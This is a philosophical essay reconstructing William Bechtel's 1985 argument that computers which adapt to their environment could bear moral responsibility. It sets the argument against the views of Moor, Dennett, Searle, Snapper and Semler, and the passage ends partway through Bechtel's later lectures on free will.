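# William Bechtel's "Attributing Responsibility to Computer Systems" (1985)

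## The question Bechtel asked and the answer he gave

In "Attributing Responsibility to Computer Systems" (*Metaphilosophy*, October 1985), the philosopher William Bechtel argued that some future computers could be morally responsible for their own decisions, and that human beings would still be responsible for preparing them to make those decisions. A morally responsible agent, in this sense, is a fitting target of praise or blame for what it does. The computers Bechtel had in mind would have internal states that are about the world, as a person's beliefs and desires are, and would have adapted their behaviour to their surroundings.

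Bechtel is a philosopher of cognitive science and biology, now emeritus at the University of California, San Diego. He is best known for later work on mechanistic explanation, which accounts for what a system does in terms of its parts, their operations and their organisation. *Discovering Complexity* (1993), written with Robert Richardson, was a major source of that approach.

This account of the 1985 article relies on quotations and reports by other writers and on Bechtel's own later work. The law professor Leon Wein (1992), in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, quoted two passages and paraphrased others while arguing that machines could bear legal duties. Bechtel was one of several scholars who commented on parts of Wein's manuscript, though Wein does not specify which parts. Kari Gwen Coleman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*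 (2004), summarised the argument in a paragraph and quoted a phrase from it. One more sentence comes from *Computer Ethics*, a review Bruce Sesnovich (1986) wrote for a newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Bechtel (1996) returned to the subject in *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks* and cited the earlier article, misdating it to 1984. The direct quotations total only about half a dozen sentences, so this account takes much of the argument's structure from paraphrases.

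### Expert systems and the 1985 issue

By the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence had set more modest goals. Enthusiasts in the 1950s and 1960s had promised a computer chess champion within a decade. Bechtel later wrote that the next two decades brought "slower but real progress". Some of this progress was in expert systems, programs that apply the rules of human specialists to a narrow problem. A standard example was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections.

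The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, described how MYCIN worked. The program asked the physician for laboratory results and other facts about the case, and gave its conclusions about which organisms were present. It then asked about allergies, kidney and liver function and the site of the infection, and recommended a treatment. It had more than 200 rules, each pairing a set of preconditions with a conclusion or an action. Because the rules were explicit, the program could also show why it needed a given fact and how it had arrived at its recommendation. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found the recommended therapy acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor adds that experts disagreed with each other about the right therapy in some cases, so nobody could have satisfied all of them every time.

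A human consultant who gave bad advice of that sort would be open to blame. Coleman writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that computers have taken over tasks from people who were answerable for the results, which creates an impression that the responsibility has passed to the computers too. Coleman, following the philosopher John Ladd, calls this impression an illusion. Bechtel thought the impression might one day be correct for some machines.

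Bechtel's article appeared in a special issue on computers and ethics. Terrell Ward Bynum edited the issue, which Blackwell also published as a book, according to Mitcham's (1995) bibliography, *Computers, Information and Ethics*. The field was young and still needed a definition. In the opening article, *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) defined computer ethics as studying the nature and social impact of computer technology and working out justified policies for using it ethically.

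Bechtel's eleven-page article came right after one by John Snapper and right before one by Dan Lloyd. Snapper imagined a "mechanical medic" that would diagnose and treat patients, and asked whether the law should hold the machine itself liable for harm, with compulsory insurance to pay the damages. He limited his question to legal liability because, he argued, a computer cannot take an attitude such as regret towards its choices. Lloyd held that conscious machines are conceptually possible and would eventually be technically possible, and he worried about a clash between the rights of artificial minds and human values. Bynum contributed an appendix arguing that beliefs, desires and expectations do not depend on biochemistry, so a machine could have them without it. Coleman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility*, finds Bynum's account similar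 to Bechtel's.

Sesnovich placed Bechtel "one step further" than Snapper because Bechtel was willing to consider moral as well as legal responsibility. None of the sentences these writers quote from Bechtel mentions consciousness, which was Lloyd's subject.

### Moor's position: computers decide, but only as causes

Bechtel went beyond a limit that Moor had set in his 1979 paper. Moor argued there that computers make decisions in a full sense of the word. He distinguished a narrow sense of "making a decision", which is just arriving at a choice (such as picking a card in a card trick), from a broad sense that also includes finding the options, weighing them, and selecting one on that basis. A sceptic might grant that computers decide in the narrow sense, as a coin toss can, but deny that they ever decide in the broad one.

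Moor's counterexample was Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers. The program could not search the whole game, which would involve perhaps 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves and take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. Instead it looked a few moves ahead, as human players do, and scored the resulting positions with a polynomial. Each term represented a feature of the arrangement of pieces and had a weight. Over many games, some of them against itself, the program adjusted the weights and tried different features. It played poorly at first but improved until it beat a champion. Moor considered this a paradigm of deciding in the broad sense. He did not think it mattered that human players do not use polynomials, since they could in principle, only much more slowly.

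Moor took up two further objections. To the objection that real decisions are conscious, he replied that drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else. The other objection is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor answered by distinguishing the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, which comes from being in the right situation and having the authority. Many people have the ability to make a United States president's decisions, but only one has the power. Voters use the president to make decisions, yet the president is still a decision maker, and people can delegate power to a computer in the same way.

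In the passage that Wein quotes, Moor allows that computers are causally responsible for their decisions, meaning that they bring the outcomes about, but holds that "they are not legally or morally responsible for their decisions". His reason there is that the computers under discussion are not persons. He had said earlier in the paper that he would leave aside the idea of computers as persons, so his denial covers only machines like MYCIN and Samuel's checkers player. Bechtel took up the question this left open, which is what a different sort of machine would need in order to be legally or morally responsible.

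### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" is hard to use in an argument because it has several meanings. Coleman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates them using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. These can all arise in one case, such as when a doctor on night duty prescribes penicillin to a patient whose chart records an allergy to it, and the patient has a severe reaction.

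Role-responsibility concerns the duties that come with a social position. The doctor is responsible for the patients on the ward, which includes reading their charts. Causal responsibility concerns what brought the outcome about. The prescription caused the reaction, and would have done so even if somebody had tampered with the chart and the doctor had no way of knowing. Liability-responsibility concerns who must legally answer and pay for the harm. It usually requires fault, which here would be the failure to check, although under strict liability the law can demand payment without proof of fault. Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about what to do in light of them, and control one's conduct accordingly. If a high fever had left the doctor delirious that night, it might make no sense even to ask whether the doctor was to blame.

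The first two senses apply fairly easily when MYCIN takes the doctor's place, since the program has a job to do and its bad advice can cause harm. Legislators could settle liability by statute, much as Snapper proposed. Capacity is harder to apply, and it is the sense that Bechtel's claim concerns. In the passage Wein quotes from page 298, Bechtel grants that a causal role may be enough under strict liability but denies that it is enough in most moral contexts: "We require in addition that it make sense to assign praise or blame". This is close to Hart's fourth sense as Coleman explains it, though the similarity is not evidence that Bechtel was working from Hart. Bechtel's claim that a computer could have the capacity for blame does not imply that any computer deserves blame for a particular mistake, just as a competent doctor may be blameless when a treatment fails.

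The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, which replaced Coleman's, starts from the statement that moral responsibility is about human action. Bechtel can be read as asking whether responsibility requires being human, or only a set of features that humans happen to have and something else might come to have.

### The argument in steps

The following is a reconstruction, and the numbering and much of the wording are not Bechtel's.

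1. Causing an outcome is not enough to make an agent morally responsible for it. It must also make sense to praise or blame the agent.
2. It makes sense to praise or blame an agent for a decision only if the agent decided on the basis of its own beliefs and desires about the world.
3. A computer that works within an environment and adapts its responses to that environment could have such beliefs and desires, and could decide on the basis of them.
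4. A computer like that would have every feature that people take into account when they hold one another responsible.
5. So a computer like that could be morally responsible for its decisions.

The first step is the passage from page 298. The second and third rely on paraphrase. Wein reports Bechtel's view, from pages 304 and 305, that a machine that learns to make appropriate decisions as it adapts to its surroundings may properly be said to have chosen among the alternatives based on its own beliefs and desires. Coleman's summary is broadly consistent with this. The fourth step comes from a sentence Sesnovich quotes about computers that are placed in an environment and adapt their behavior to it. With such machines, Bechtel wrote, "it would seem that we have captured all those features of human beings" that matter when people hold one another responsible. Sesnovich omitted some words from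 the description of the machines, so Bechtel may have listed a further condition there.

Bechtel's argument needs its fourth step, the claim that responsibility requires nothing beyond beliefs and desires about the world. Without that step, the argument establishes only that responsibility requires such beliefs and desires and that a computer could have them. It doesn't follow that a computer could be responsible, just as a learner driver who is old enough to hold a licence doesn't get one on the basis of age alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summary omits the step and introduces the conclusion with "therefore". The sentence in Sesnovich's review includes the claim, qualified by "it would seem".

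This is probably also where the argument is most open to objection. Anyone who thinks that responsibility takes something more will reject the fourth step while accepting the other three. Hart's capacity-responsibility already includes an understanding of norms, and a machine might have many accurate beliefs about infections without understanding what it owes to a patient. A dog lives in an environment, adapts to it, and on most views has beliefs and desires, but few people would call it morally responsible in the way that an adult is. A defender of Bechtel might answer that responsibility comes in degrees, and the law offers some support for this. Wein cites the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, who pointed out that English common law treats dogs as neither human nor totally without responsibility. That answer saves the fourth step but weakens the conclusion, which becomes only that computers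 could be responsible to some degree, perhaps a low one.

The conclusion does not apply to the machines of 1985. MYCIN got its facts from a physician's answers and its rules from specialists, and did not interact directly with patients or bacteria. Samuel's program did adapt, but only to the environment of a checkerboard. The five steps also do not cover the responsibility of the people involved. Bechtel's view that humans will "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take responsibility", which Coleman quotes from page 297, is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

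The third step needs support from the philosophy of mind, since a critic can ask why anything inside a computer should count as a belief about the world. According to Coleman, Bechtel relied here on a modified version of Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour one can predict by ascribing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. Bechtel had reason to modify the idea, because a chess computer can meet Dennett's standard without ever having adapted to anything beyond the board. Dennett wrote in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* that Deep Blue is an intentional system.

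## How a computer's states could be about the world

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the idea by imagining a person playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. In principle, the person could work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, but there are far too many variables. People mostly take this "physical stance" towards breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in. The person could instead take the "design stance", assuming that every part does its job and following the program's instructions by hand. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

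The player can still take the intentional stance and ask what move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and information. The goals might include checkmate and capturing pieces, and the information might include the opponent's fondness for trading knights for bishops. Dennett considered it a small step to call the information beliefs and the goals desires, because the computer must have the information in a way that lets it choose moves. Someone who owns an encyclopedia in a language they can't read has the information in a sense, but can't use it to choose anything.

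### From the interpreter to the environment

On Dennett's account, whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how a particular person tries to predict it, and he did not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine and the physical stance when repairing it. Philosophers call this view instrumentalism because it treats talk of beliefs as a tool for prediction rather than a description of something inside the system. Stich, in *Collected Papers, Volume 1* (2011), thought that much of Dennett's account was close to true, but wanted to rebuild the notion of an intentional system without the instrumentalism.

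Instrumentalism causes no problems when we predict a chess computer's moves, but it does when we ask whether a computer deserves blame. Suppose a bank's computer refuses loans unfairly. A customer can predict its decisions only by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, while an engineer who knows the code can predict them from the design. If the computer has beliefs only relative to a way of predicting it, as instrumentalism holds, then whether it can deserve blame seems to depend on who is predicting it. Bechtel's argument requires the computer to have beliefs and desires of its own.

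In his paper, Dennett asked when the intentional stance is likely to work, and imagined travellers who find unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet. If the creatures evolved by natural selection, the travellers can expect them to respond suitably to common events around them. Once the travellers know what endangers and sustains the creatures, they can begin to ascribe beliefs and desires to them. Dennett treated this evolutionary history as a reason to expect good predictions, but Bechtel seems to have turned it into part of what makes the beliefs real.

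Coleman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not describe how Bechtel modified Dennett's concept. Wein's paraphrase indicates that the change involved adaptation, and so do Bechtel's remarks on forgiving a computer, which Wein quotes from page 305. Bechtel suggested that forgiveness might mean attributing a malfunction to unusual circumstances, or to defects in "the environment in which it learned its typical response patterns", rather than to how the computer had adapted. This implies that a mistake is the computer's own when it comes from how the computer adapted. How it adapted is a fact about its history and is the same for the customer and the engineer.

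Functionalism defines each kind of mental state by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. A belief that the road is icy is, roughly, a state that icy-looking roads tend to produce and that makes a driver who wants to arrive safely slow down. An electronic circuit could do that job. But functionalism alone may not determine what a state is about, since the same internal pattern of causes and effects can fit more than one subject. Adaptation is supposed to determine which subject the state is about.

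### Rules written by hand and responses learned

Bechtel (1989), in *Connectionism and Intentionality*, gave a fuller account of how adaptation might do this. He began with programs that manipulate symbols according to formal rules. The symbols are arbitrary, so nothing about the symbol for Sarah connects it to Sarah. If a program performs two tasks equally well, nothing in it makes its symbols more about the objects of one task than about those of the other. The users supply the interpretation. MYCIN, for instance, would run the same way if somebody replaced the names of bacteria and drugs throughout its rules with the names of car faults and repairs.

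Bechtel was also not satisfied with the philosopher Fred Dretske's proposal that a symbol is about whatever normally causes it to become active. Critics had pointed out that a purely causal account has difficulty explaining error. If horses on dark nights regularly set off the symbol for a cow, it is hard to say why this is a mistake and not a sign that the symbol is also about those horses. Bechtel added that what people mean by a word shifts with the context, while a symbol stays fixed. He cited the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who found that people's ratings of how typical an example is of its category varied surprisingly over time.

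Bechtel saw more promise in connectionist networks, in which simple units activate one another through weighted connections and training adjusts the weights. In a network with only an input layer and an output layer, training makes the output units sensitive to the relevant features of the input, so the network's responses adapt to what they represent. But the researcher chooses the outputs and could pair any input with any output, so Bechtel granted that the connection was still largely arbitrary. Networks with "hidden" units between input and output are more promising, because the hidden units develop responses that nobody chose.

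Bechtel's example was a network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on two family trees, one British and one Italian. Given a person and a family relationship, the network had to identify the relative. Twenty-four input units, one for each person, fed into six hidden units. Six was too few for each person to have a separate unit, so the network needed a more compact way to represent them. Hinton trained it by backpropagation, which changes the weights to reduce the error in the output, and the network came to represent people by their family tree, their generation and their branch of the family. Bechtel argued that a system learns hidden states like these in response to its inputs and then uses the states to deal with those inputs. He concluded that it is natural to see the states as being about the things that supply the inputs.

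But Hinton's network can be relabelled just as MYCIN can. If someone named its input and output units after racehorses, it would do equally well with two pedigrees of the same shape. Bechtel recognised that this difficulty arose because the researcher had already decided how to represent the inputs. He proposed connecting the network to sensory receptors that pick up information directly from the environment. The hidden units' responses would then be the system's own most basic way of sorting what it encounters.

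In the notes to his 1996 essay, Bechtel pointed to researchers such as Stefano Nolfi, Jeffrey Elman and Domenico Parisi, who were putting networks into robots. In some of this work, they also evolved the network's design with a genetic algorithm, which varies computer code at random and keeps the improved versions. Bechtel had argued in 1993 that such approaches were important for creating networks with "genuine intentionality". Contact with the world therefore matters as much as learning, since a robot that has learned to avoid a staircase has no labels that someone could swap.

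Adaptation also gives Bechtel a possible answer to the problem of error. If the robot's staircase state developed because it prevented falls down stairs, then it is an error when a shadow triggers the state, even if shadows often do. The answer is incomplete because training may not determine what the state is about. If every staircase in training was dark, the state might be about stairs or dark edges, since avoiding either would have prevented the same falls.

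It is harder to say how much it matters whether a robot's states were learned or written in by an engineer. Suppose an engineer copies the trained robot's weights into a new robot that has never moved. The copy's states may be about the world because of the original's training. But suppose another engineer types in the same weights by coincidence, without having seen the original. This robot will behave exactly like the trained one. If only one of them has beliefs about stairs, then having beliefs depends on a history that makes no difference to behavior. That is awkward for functionalists, who define a belief by what a state does. A defender of Bechtel could say that the robot with typed-in weights gets its beliefs once it starts adjusting to real stairs. But then having beliefs would require a continuing ability to adapt, and a fully trained machine that had stopped learning might not have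 any.

Something other than the system itself can also do the adapting. Newborn animals have responses they never learned, because natural selection fitted their ancestors to an environment. Programmers do something similar when they test hand-written rules on real cases and rewrite the ones that fail, and the specialists behind MYCIN's rules knew about infections from experience. This may give us some grounds for saying that MYCIN's states are about infections, though weaker and less direct grounds than we have for saying that the robot's states are about stairs. The contrast suggests that the difference between machines with beliefs and machines without them is probably one of degree.

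*Does the Eye Know Calculus?* contrasts a falling stone, which conforms perfectly to a physical law without knowing it, with a cook who follows a memorised recipe. Walking is between the two, since evolution has refined whatever controls it to extract relevant information from the senses. Bechtel's condition rules out the stone, because nothing has fitted its fall to its surroundings. But it seems to admit the mechanism that controls walking, which falls far short of a set of beliefs for which anybody could deserve blame.

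### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no program could produce real understanding just by manipulating symbols. As Bechtel describes the argument, Searle imagines himself following a set of rules for handling Chinese characters. He keeps up a conversation in Chinese without understanding it or even knowing that it is a conversation in Chinese. He would behave the same way if the characters had quite different meanings. Since people do know what their thoughts are about, Searle concluded that the symbol-manipulating approach leaves out "intrinsic" intentionality, the kind that does not depend on an outside interpreter. He attributed intrinsic intentionality to the biological character of mental states, but Bechtel notes that few others found this explanation satisfying.

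Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn applied the argument to responsibility in 1992. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that computers cannot be moral agents because they lack the intentionality that responsibility requires. Bechtel also thought responsibility requires intentionality, but he differs from them on whether a computer could ever have it.

Searle's room doesn't meet Bechtel's condition either. The man inside follows fixed rules and has not adapted to anything the characters stand for, so Bechtel could accept the thought experiment and reply that it describes the wrong kind of system. But in a note to the 1996 essay, Bechtel takes Searle's conclusion to apply even to AI systems with robotic bodies that seem to meet Bechtel's conditions, and he gives a separate reply.

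Part of Searle's case is that people know directly what their thoughts are about. Bechtel argues that this is an illusion created by language. When a person sees a dog, some internal state represents the dog. The person can also put into words that they are thinking about a dog, and they then seem to know the thought's content directly. In Bechtel's view, the person has used one representational system, language, to specify the content of another. If this fully explains why thoughts seem to have intrinsic meaning, that appearance gives no reason to think a machine with two such systems would lack something people have.

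Bechtel's reply to Searle weakens the contrast between people and machines, but it doesn't establish that any machine has intentionality. Searle could also answer that the word "dog" must already mean something before anyone can use it to specify what a thought is about. Bechtel would then have to explain what the word means too, perhaps by how children adapt their speech to dogs and to other speakers. His reply therefore depends on the adaptation account being right, so it can't be an independent argument for that account.

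### Whether responsibility needs consciousness

A critic might accept all this and still think that only something capable of experience can have beliefs. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, attributes a similar view to Friedman and Kahn, who held that intentionality requires experiencing psychological states. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, calls it "almost a foregone conclusion" that robots cannot be morally responsible, partly because they lack consciousness, intentionality or empathy.

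One reply is to accept the consciousness requirement but question whether machines must fail it. In the 1985 appendix, as Wein quotes it, Bynum observed that consciousness comes in degrees, from deep coma through faintness and fogginess to full awareness. The simple robots of the time did not seem fully conscious, but he asked whether anyone could be sure that a machine couldn't have a low level of consciousness. Even if a machine could, that level might not be enough for responsibility.

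Semler denies that a moral agent needs phenomenal consciousness, which is the felt quality of experience, such as the hurting of a pain. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs "access" consciousness, meaning that information in one part of its mind is available for reasoning and memory elsewhere. But Semler argues that acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and that many of these have no feel. Someone packing a passport for Zurich may rely on the belief that Switzerland is a country without experiencing anything in particular. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either.

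But these examples involve conscious people, and a critic can say that an unfelt belief is a belief only because its owner could bring it to mind. The examples don't show that a being with no experience at all could have beliefs. Semler argues more generally that the main theories of belief define it by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, without reference to experience. The critic then has to offer a different theory, though the argument won't persuade someone who already rejects those theories for leaving experience out.

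Semler then turns to moral abilities, where pain is perhaps the hardest case. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. The philosopher Carissa Véliz has objected that moral agents must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler answers that people sometimes have to act against such feelings, and that what matters is whether an agent would decide differently if the reasons were different. Moral understanding involves abilities such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, putting it into one's own words and applying it to a new case, none of which obviously requires experience.

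If Semler is right, Bechtel did not need to show that a computer could be conscious. But Semler requires more of a moral agent than Bechtel does. Toddlers act intentionally and adapt very quickly to their surroundings, but Semler argues that they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. A computer could likewise satisfy Bechtel's condition for having beliefs but lack moral concepts, and so not be a moral agent on Semler's view.

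### Language-model agents

Bechtel set out his condition before today's language-model agents existed, so applying it to them goes beyond what he wrote. Each agent relies on a network trained on very large amounts of text and carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Nobody writes the agent's responses by hand, and the network's hidden units develop their own ways of representing the input, as Hinton's did, so to that extent the agent satisfies Bechtel's condition.

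A language model's contact with the world is more doubtful. A network that learns from text about rain adapts to how people write about rain. What they write depends on the rain they have seen, so the network's states are connected to rain, but only through people's experience, as MYCIN's were to infections. Developers also train agents on programming tasks in which the code either works or fails, and there the agent adapts to the code itself and not just to descriptions of it. By Bechtel's standard, an agent's states about a file it is editing are therefore better candidates for beliefs than its states about the weather. Cameras and other sensors could extend its contact with the world further.

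An AI agent's underlying network often stays fixed during use, so the agent adjusts to a task only through the record of what has happened so far. If Bechtel required continuing adaptation, this kind of adjustment would have to count. But his remark about forgiving a computer suggests that past learning would be enough, since it refers to the environment in which the computer "learned" its responses.

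Instead of waiting for a single test, lawyers could use the factor-based approach to artificial intentionality that Gervais and Nay (2026) propose in *The Phantom Agent*. Whatever factors a court uses, an agent's own statements about its beliefs would be weak evidence by Bechtel's standard. He thought that people report their thoughts by using one representational system to specify the contents of another. A language model can learn to produce similar reports by imitating human ones, whether or not they match anything inside it. To check, researchers would have to compare the reports with the internal states that guide the agent's behavior.

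## Responsibility without an uncaused will

A computer's designers choose how it learns, its surroundings supply what it learns from, and its later decisions follow from both, so it can seem unfair to blame the computer for those decisions. In *Computer Systems*, Deborah Johnson argues that computers cannot be moral agents for a related reason. Even if they had mental states, she writes, they would lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom.

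People's decisions have causes too, including their genes and upbringing. Compatibilism is the view that people can be responsible even if every action has sufficient causes. Handing money to a robber and giving it to charity both have causes, and compatibilists distinguish the two by the kind of cause. Bechtel's argument seems to need compatibilism or something close to it, although the sentences other writers quote from the article don't mention determinism.

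In Bechtel's view, as Wein reports it, the right kind of cause is the machine's own beliefs and desires. Dennett's remarks on chess in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* help explain why a decision can still be the machine's own despite a programmer's earlier work. IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. While its king was under fierce attack, it captured a stray pawn, a move Dennett thought its principal designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, would never have dared to consider. Dennett credited Deep Blue with the win, just as he credited Kasparov, not Kasparov's teachers, with Kasparov's wins.

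Wein adds that an adapted machine's decisions would be voluntary, in the sense that nothing outside coerces them. This claim is Wein's own, since he cites Bechtel only for the sentence before it. Wein also writes that such machines would be responsible in the sense that they would presumably have behaved differently if they had evolved differently. Neither addition does much to show that a machine is responsible, because similar claims are true of a thermostat, which nobody blames. Nothing coerces a thermostat, and with a different spring it would have switched the heating on at a different temperature. The argument therefore depends on Bechtel's appeal to the machine's own beliefs and desires.

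### Regret and pardon

Snapper agreed that a computer can choose deliberately, but he objected that it can't have feelings about its choice afterwards. He took the importance of those feelings from Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, people praise and blame voluntary acts, but they pardon and sometimes pity involuntary ones. A nurse who gives the wrong pill because somebody mislabelled the bottle acts involuntarily if she later regrets it. If she doesn't care, Aristotle would call the act "non-voluntary".

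In the passage Wein quotes, Snapper argues that these distinctions make no sense for a computer. Science fiction aside, he writes, "we should not feel pity for a computer or pardon a computer". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that computers cannot be morally responsible for their decisions because those decisions cannot be voluntary.

Bechtel replied that forgiving a computer might mean tracing its malfunction to unusual circumstances or a poor learning environment. On this definition, forgiveness depends only on where the fault was, not on whether the computer feels regret.

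Most people would call this excusing the computer, which is different from forgiving it. If a friend misses dinner because of a train strike, there is nothing to forgive, whereas forgiving a friend who didn't bother to come means giving up some justified resentment. Bechtel's suggestion covers only the first case. It is closer to Aristotle's pardon, which is also given to people who don't deserve blame, so it answers part of Snapper's objection, but it doesn't show that a computer could regret anything or that anyone could reasonably resent it.

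Bechtel could still deny that responsibility requires regret. Dennett points out that the law's idea of a guilty mind, *mens rea*, doesn't require a capacity for remorse. Courts don't excuse a murderer for being cold-blooded, and Dennett thinks Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*, would qualify too. Snapper may be right about how people ordinarily judge, though people could be wrong to judge this way. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* cites studies in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. In these studies, guilt, pride and regret helped to explain people's judgements.

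### Two mistakes by a mechanical medic

As an invented example of Bechtel's suggestion, suppose that Snapper's mechanical medic decides which emergency patients to admit, and that it meets Bechtel's conditions for having beliefs and desires. It trained on thousands of cases, including calm patients who were having heart attacks, and doctors corrected its mistakes. It still came to treat calmness as a sign of health, because this shortcut saved time and was usually right. It then sends home a calm woman with chest pain, who dies of a heart attack. On Bechtel's view, it is appropriate to blame the medic because the fault is in how it adapted.

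Now suppose the medic never learned the shortcut, but a loose electrode makes the woman's heart reading look normal. The medic sends her home, as a good doctor with the same reading might have done. Unusual circumstances explain the mistake, so the medic doesn't deserve blame. It also wouldn't deserve blame if the hospital had never told it what happened to the patients it sent home, since it would have had no chance to learn that some of them were seriously ill.

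This last excuse could cover too many cases. The medic also learned the shortcut somewhere, and better training might have prevented it. If every environment that someone could improve counts as deficient, no machine will ever be to blame. Bechtel therefore needs a standard for a good enough environment, perhaps one in which most learners of the same kind come to do the job well. Judges face a similar problem with defendants who had terrible childhoods, and they have no precise standard either.

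It's also unclear whether finding the fault in the medic amounts to blaming it. A mechanic who concludes that worn brakes, rather than an icy road, caused a crash doesn't think the brakes behaved badly. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) asks what good it would do to blame a computer. When a human official makes a mistake, people can challenge the official's reasoning.

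A medic that could respond to criticism would be less like the brakes. If a doctor explained that calm patients can be having heart attacks, and the medic changed its decisions for that reason, the criticism would do part of what blame does between people. But people who blame someone often also feel resentment and expect an apology. Bechtel's remarks on forgiveness give a way to decide when a machine is at fault, though they don't show that such a fault deserves more than a repair.

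### Dennett's stricter condition

In his essay on HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Dennett required more for responsibility than Bechtel's reported conditions do. He held that a morally responsible agent must have "higher-order" intentionality, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't search the same branch of the game twice, but only because its designers built in that policy. As far as Dennett knew, it couldn't notice a theme in its own play and criticise it. HAL, by contrast, remarks that he can't get rid of a suspicion about the mission.

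The medic that sends calm patients home has beliefs about patients. To meet Dennett's condition, it would also have to be able to notice that it relies on calmness and ask whether it should. This requirement is reasonable because an agent that can't examine its own habits can correct them only when somebody else finds the mistake. A machine could meet Bechtel's condition but not Dennett's, because it can adapt through feedback without having beliefs about its beliefs. Dennett also wanted a responsible machine to understand human life, though he thought a little understanding would be enough.

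Dennett then considered what might excuse HAL, including insanity, brainwashing and duress. His treatment of brainwashing suggests a way to limit the excuse Bechtel allows for a poor learning environment. Dennett thought training counts as brainwashing if it leaves the agent unable to think for itself, so that it doesn't respond to new evidence and reasons. By that test, poor training would excuse the medic's first mistakes, but not a later refusal to learn from good evidence it was able to weigh.

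Dennett and Bechtel also seem to differ about whether a machine's actual history matters. Dennett argued that programmers could in principle give a machine a complete but false life history, and that it would then have the same moral standing as a machine that had really lived that life. On Bechtel's approach, such a machine would be like the robot whose weights were typed in, and its mistakes could not come from how it had adapted.

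### Whether switching a machine off would punish it

Wilks compared machines with dogs and thought the difficulty would be how to blame and punish machines. He believed people punish dogs much as they punish one another only because dogs' bodies are so similar to ours. In a note to the 1996 essay, Bechtel considered whether switching off an AI system would really punish it. He thought this depended partly on whether it made sense to say the system had interests. Researchers in artificial life, who build systems that imitate living things, were trying to design something like interests. Bechtel did not pursue the question further and assumed that future systems would have motivational states.

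A hospital might switch off the medic to protect its patients, just as it would withdraw a dangerous drug. For this to be a punishment, the medic would have to lose something that mattered to it. Having a goal may not be enough for anything to matter to a machine, since Deep Blue had the goal of checkmate and few people would think that unplugging it mid-game harmed it. If machines have no interests, nobody can punish them, but it doesn't follow that nobody can blame them, since people blame the dead, who can't be punished either.

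### Bechtel's later account of freedom

Bechtel took up free will directly in the sixth of his Mercier lectures, *Mechanism's Bugaboos* (2003). He wanted to show that human beings, rather than computers, could be free and responsible even if their brains were entirely mechanisms. He may not yet have held these views in 1985, when the *Metaphilosophy* article appeared.

Bechtel argued that an uncaused action would be a poor model of a free one. If the lectern in front of him fell over for no apparent reason, the audience might joke that it disagreed with the talk, but then they would be giving it a reason, and on many accounts reasons are causes. Similarly, if a random event in someone's neurons made them give to charity, we would learn little about them from the gift. Bechtel cited David Hume, who thought that actions bring credit or shame only when they come from "some cause in the characters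 and dispositions of the person". This also counts against relying on chance in machines, as Wein does when he emphasises that future learning machines would be nondeterministic.

The usual objection is that responsible people must have been able to do otherwise. Bechtel imagined a woman who gives to charity because of her deepest values. She can defend her reasons and answer objections, and she couldn't refuse to give without becoming a different sort of person. He considered her a model of responsibility. He suggested that it may be enough that she would have acted differently if she had deliberated and chosen differently. Critics of this kind of analysis point out that someone with a severe phobia can meet the same condition, since he would touch the spider if he chose to but can't bring himself to choose it. Bechtel acknowledged that his condition needed more careful work.

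Bechtel was less convincing about predictability. He thought that responsibility would be in doubt if our behaviour were as easy to predict as a conditioned animal's, but argued that the brain is so complex that the most efficient way to find out what it will do is to let it run. His figure of about a trillion neurons is more than ten times the usual estimate today, though the difference hardly affects his point. But the charitable woman is very predictable, and Bechtel rightly held her responsible anyway. Whether someone acts for reasons they can reconsider seems to matter more than whether other people can predict what they will do.

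The lecture's discussion of values raises a harder problem for responsible computers. A chess program represents the goal of checkmate, but it doesn't seem to care about winning. Bechtel connected caring with emotion, using the case of a patient called EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation. EVR's IQ stayed at about 140, but he began turning up late for work and leaving tasks unfinished. Antoine Bechara and the Damasios, who studied him, gave him a gambling task with four decks of cards. Two decks paid modest sums and made money over time, while the other two paid more but had penalties that outweighed the gains.

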